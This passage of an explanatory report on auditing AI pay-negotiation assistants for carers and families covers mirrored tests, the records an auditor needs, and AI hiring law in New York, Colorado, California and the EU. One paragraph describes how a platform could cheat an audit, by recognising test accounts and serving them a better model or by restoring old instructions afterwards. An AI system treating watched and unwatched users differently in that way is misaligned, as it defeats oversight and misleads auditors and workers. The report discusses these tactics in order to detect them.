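The market wage and the carer's share of the range can lead an auditor to different conclusions. If a carer would accept 1,500, an equal split gives a wage of 1,950, which is 150 below the market wage. Measurement can't settle which standard is fairer, so the auditor should report both figures.

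Pay is only part of the advice, and the auditor can compare the two assistants in other ways.

| What to compare | How to measure it | What a tilt might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Plant equally serious problems for each side in draft contracts and count how many each assistant mentions | The family's assistant catches 90% of the clauses that would hurt the family, and the carer's catches 70% of those that would hurt her |
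| Effort | Count the searches and useful alternatives each assistant offers | The family gets three other candidates, and the carer gets no other jobs |
| Refusals | Send each assistant reasonable requests and count how many it declines | The carer's assistant won't draft a counter-offer, but the family's will draft any offer |
| Model | Record the version, settings and memory on each side | Employers get the newest model, and workers get a cheaper one |

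Effort is the hardest of these to judge, since a longer answer isn't necessarily a better one. Giving the two sides different models doesn't prove that the advice favours one of them, because a cheaper model may do the job well enough. But the difference is easy to check, and after Project Deal, a platform that gives workers the cheaper model ought to show that this does them no harm. Combining all these measures into one score would be a mistake, because a good pay recommendation could then hide a missed clause that deducts 350 a month for a room.

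### Mirrored tests

If the carer ends up with less than half the range, her assistant may be worse than the family's, or her position may be weaker. A mirrored test can help tell these explanations apart by swapping the assistants' roles while keeping the facts the same.

The auditor first runs the negotiation as the platform normally would. She then swaps the assistants, so that the family's usual assistant advises the carer and the carer's usual assistant advises the family. She changes only the words in their instructions that name the role. The job, the two limits, the deadlines and the pay data stay the same. She repeats both versions often enough to rule out chance, as in a leakage test.

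Suppose the average wage is 2,040 in the normal version and 2,120 when the two sides swap assistants, so the carer earns 80 more with the family's assistant. If the assistants' effects simply add up, two equally good assistants would lead to a wage of 2,080, the average of the two results, so her own assistant costs her 40. The remaining gap of 20 between 2,080 and the midpoint of 2,100 comes from her position and would exist whichever assistant she had.

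The effects may not simply add together, since the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The auditor can check by running two more versions, one with the carer's usual assistant on both sides and one with the family's. If the effects do add together, both versions should produce a wage of about 2,080.

A quicker test is to have the carer ask whether to accept 1,950 and the family ask whether to agree to 2,250, with equally good alternatives and equal time to decide. The two questions mirror each other because the carer would gain 150 over her minimum, the family would save 150 against its maximum, and both wages are equally far from the market wage. If the platform advises carers to settle 70% of the time and families 40% of the time, it is pressing carers harder.

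Some risks fall on only one side of the deal, such as an agency keeping a carer's passport. For these, the auditor should check whether the assistant gave the right warning rather than look for an equivalent on the other side.

A platform can pass a mirrored test and still produce unequal wages. Suppose both assistants are equally good, and whichever side has to settle by Saturday does 150 worse than the midpoint of 2,100. The wage is 1,950 when the carer has the deadline and 2,250 when the family has it. The platform treats the two alike, but if the carer has the deadline in 80% of real cases and the family in 20%, the average wage is 2,010, or 90 below the midpoint. This gap isn't evidence that the platform has slanted its advice, though it may still be a reason to help carers find other rooms or jobs.

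Equal results can also hide unequal treatment. A carer with scarce skills may get 2,100 despite bad advice from her assistant, when good advice would have got her 2,200. The auditor therefore needs one set of tests where the two sides have equal circumstances and another where their circumstances match those of real users.

### What the auditor needs to see

An outsider with ordinary accounts on both sides can measure the recommended wages, the warnings and the refusals. For the rest, she needs the platform's cooperation. She should get:

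- the standing instructions for both assistants, with a history of changes;
- records of which model answered each side and what information it received;
- a fixed copy of the system, so that she can repeat a test;
- the results of the platform's own trials, and the targets it used to choose between versions;
- records of real offers, wages and failed deals, without names.

The targets matter because they can make the advice favour one side even if nobody wrote that into the instructions. Real conversations would also be useful, but they contain secrets the platform has promised to protect. The auditor could analyse them on the platform's own machines and take away only totals, or ask users for permission to read their chats.

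A platform could cheat an audit in several ways. It could recognize test accounts by their short histories and tidy questions, and give them a better model than real users get. It could correct the pay advice that auditors measure while still ranking the worst jobs first for workers, which auditors might not check. It could also restore the old instructions the week after the audit.

The auditor can make cheating harder by testing without notice, using accounts with some history, and retesting after updates. The most useful check is probably to compare the advice given to test accounts with the advice given to similar real users. If the assistant tells invented carers to ask for 2,250 and real ones to ask for 2,120, the platform should have to explain the difference. The auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result, and she should be free to publish it.

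Even a simulation run honestly uses models to play the people. Real carers may ignore their assistant's advice, and real families may walk away sooner than simulated ones. The auditor should therefore also look at actual wages, how often workers accept the first offer, how many negotiations fail and how many people are still in the job three months later.

These live results are hard to interpret alone. If carers who ask for pay coaching earn less than those who don't, the coaching may be bad, or carers may ask for it when they are already in trouble. Random assignment solves this problem, and it let Anthropic attribute the price differences in Project Deal to the models. Anthropic assigned the weaker model secretly, which is tolerable for low-stakes trades such as ping-pong balls. With wages, the platform should ask for consent and give nobody an assistant worse than the current one. It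 could introduce an improved assistant in a random half of its cities first and compare wages. If the simulations predict a gain of 50 a month and actual wages don't change, the simulated people probably followed the advice more readily than real people do.

### What the law requires

New York City, Colorado and the European Union regulate AI in hiring, but none requires an audit of whether a platform's advice favours employers over workers.

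New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to assess applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Auditors can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result.

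The same guidance excludes tools that search a résumé bank or approach people who haven't applied for a specific job, which is much of what Jack & Jill's Jill does. The audit compares groups of candidates with one another, so it would not reveal that a platform had advised every worker to ask for 200 too little.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they are using AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), but this is again a rule about discrimination.

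Colorado comes closest to covering advice that favours one side. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences decisions about access to jobs, selection or pay. Whoever uses the technology must tell people beforehand and, if the outcome is bad for someone, give that person a plain explanation within thirty days. That person can also ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

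If an agency's assistant recommended offering this carer 1,900, the law might well apply, because a bad outcome can include materially lower pay. But the law compares her terms with those "offered to similarly situated consumers", so if every carer in her position gets the same low offer, the comparison shows no difference. The law is even less likely to cover her own assistant, which advises her about her choice instead of deciding anything about her. It also exempts chatbots that give information and recommendations, as long as nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use.

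Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, so the carer couldn't sue under this law. The final rules were still pending when the attorney general's department held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked that businesses' obligations start at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

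California's new rules also start on 1 January 2027, but they cover only systems that substantially replace human decisions to provide or deny something such as a job (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules won't apply if the family properly considers its assistant's advice before making an offer.

The EU AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, which brings duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so people should at least know that they are talking to an AI.

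Hiring platforms will have trouble avoiding the high-risk category. In one of its examples, the European Commission counts a system that matches candidates with vacancies as high-risk because its recommendations affect which candidates employers see and which vacancies job seekers see. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a tool can remain high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. A separate assistant that only coaches workers on pay fits the category less clearly.

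A European regulator could ask a matching platform for records that would help show whether its advice favours one side, but the Act has no test for this. Genasci Smith and colleagues think this is a general weakness of the EU's law and the American state laws, which list harmful categories in advance. An assistant that quietly favours whoever pays its operator a commission may fit none of them.

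The missing rule could be simple. New York already requires a yearly independent audit and a public summary, and Colorado will require three years of records, which may include software versions and changes. A legislature could add a requirement to publish what the platform tells each side about the same set of jobs, alongside a market wage that the platform didn't choose.
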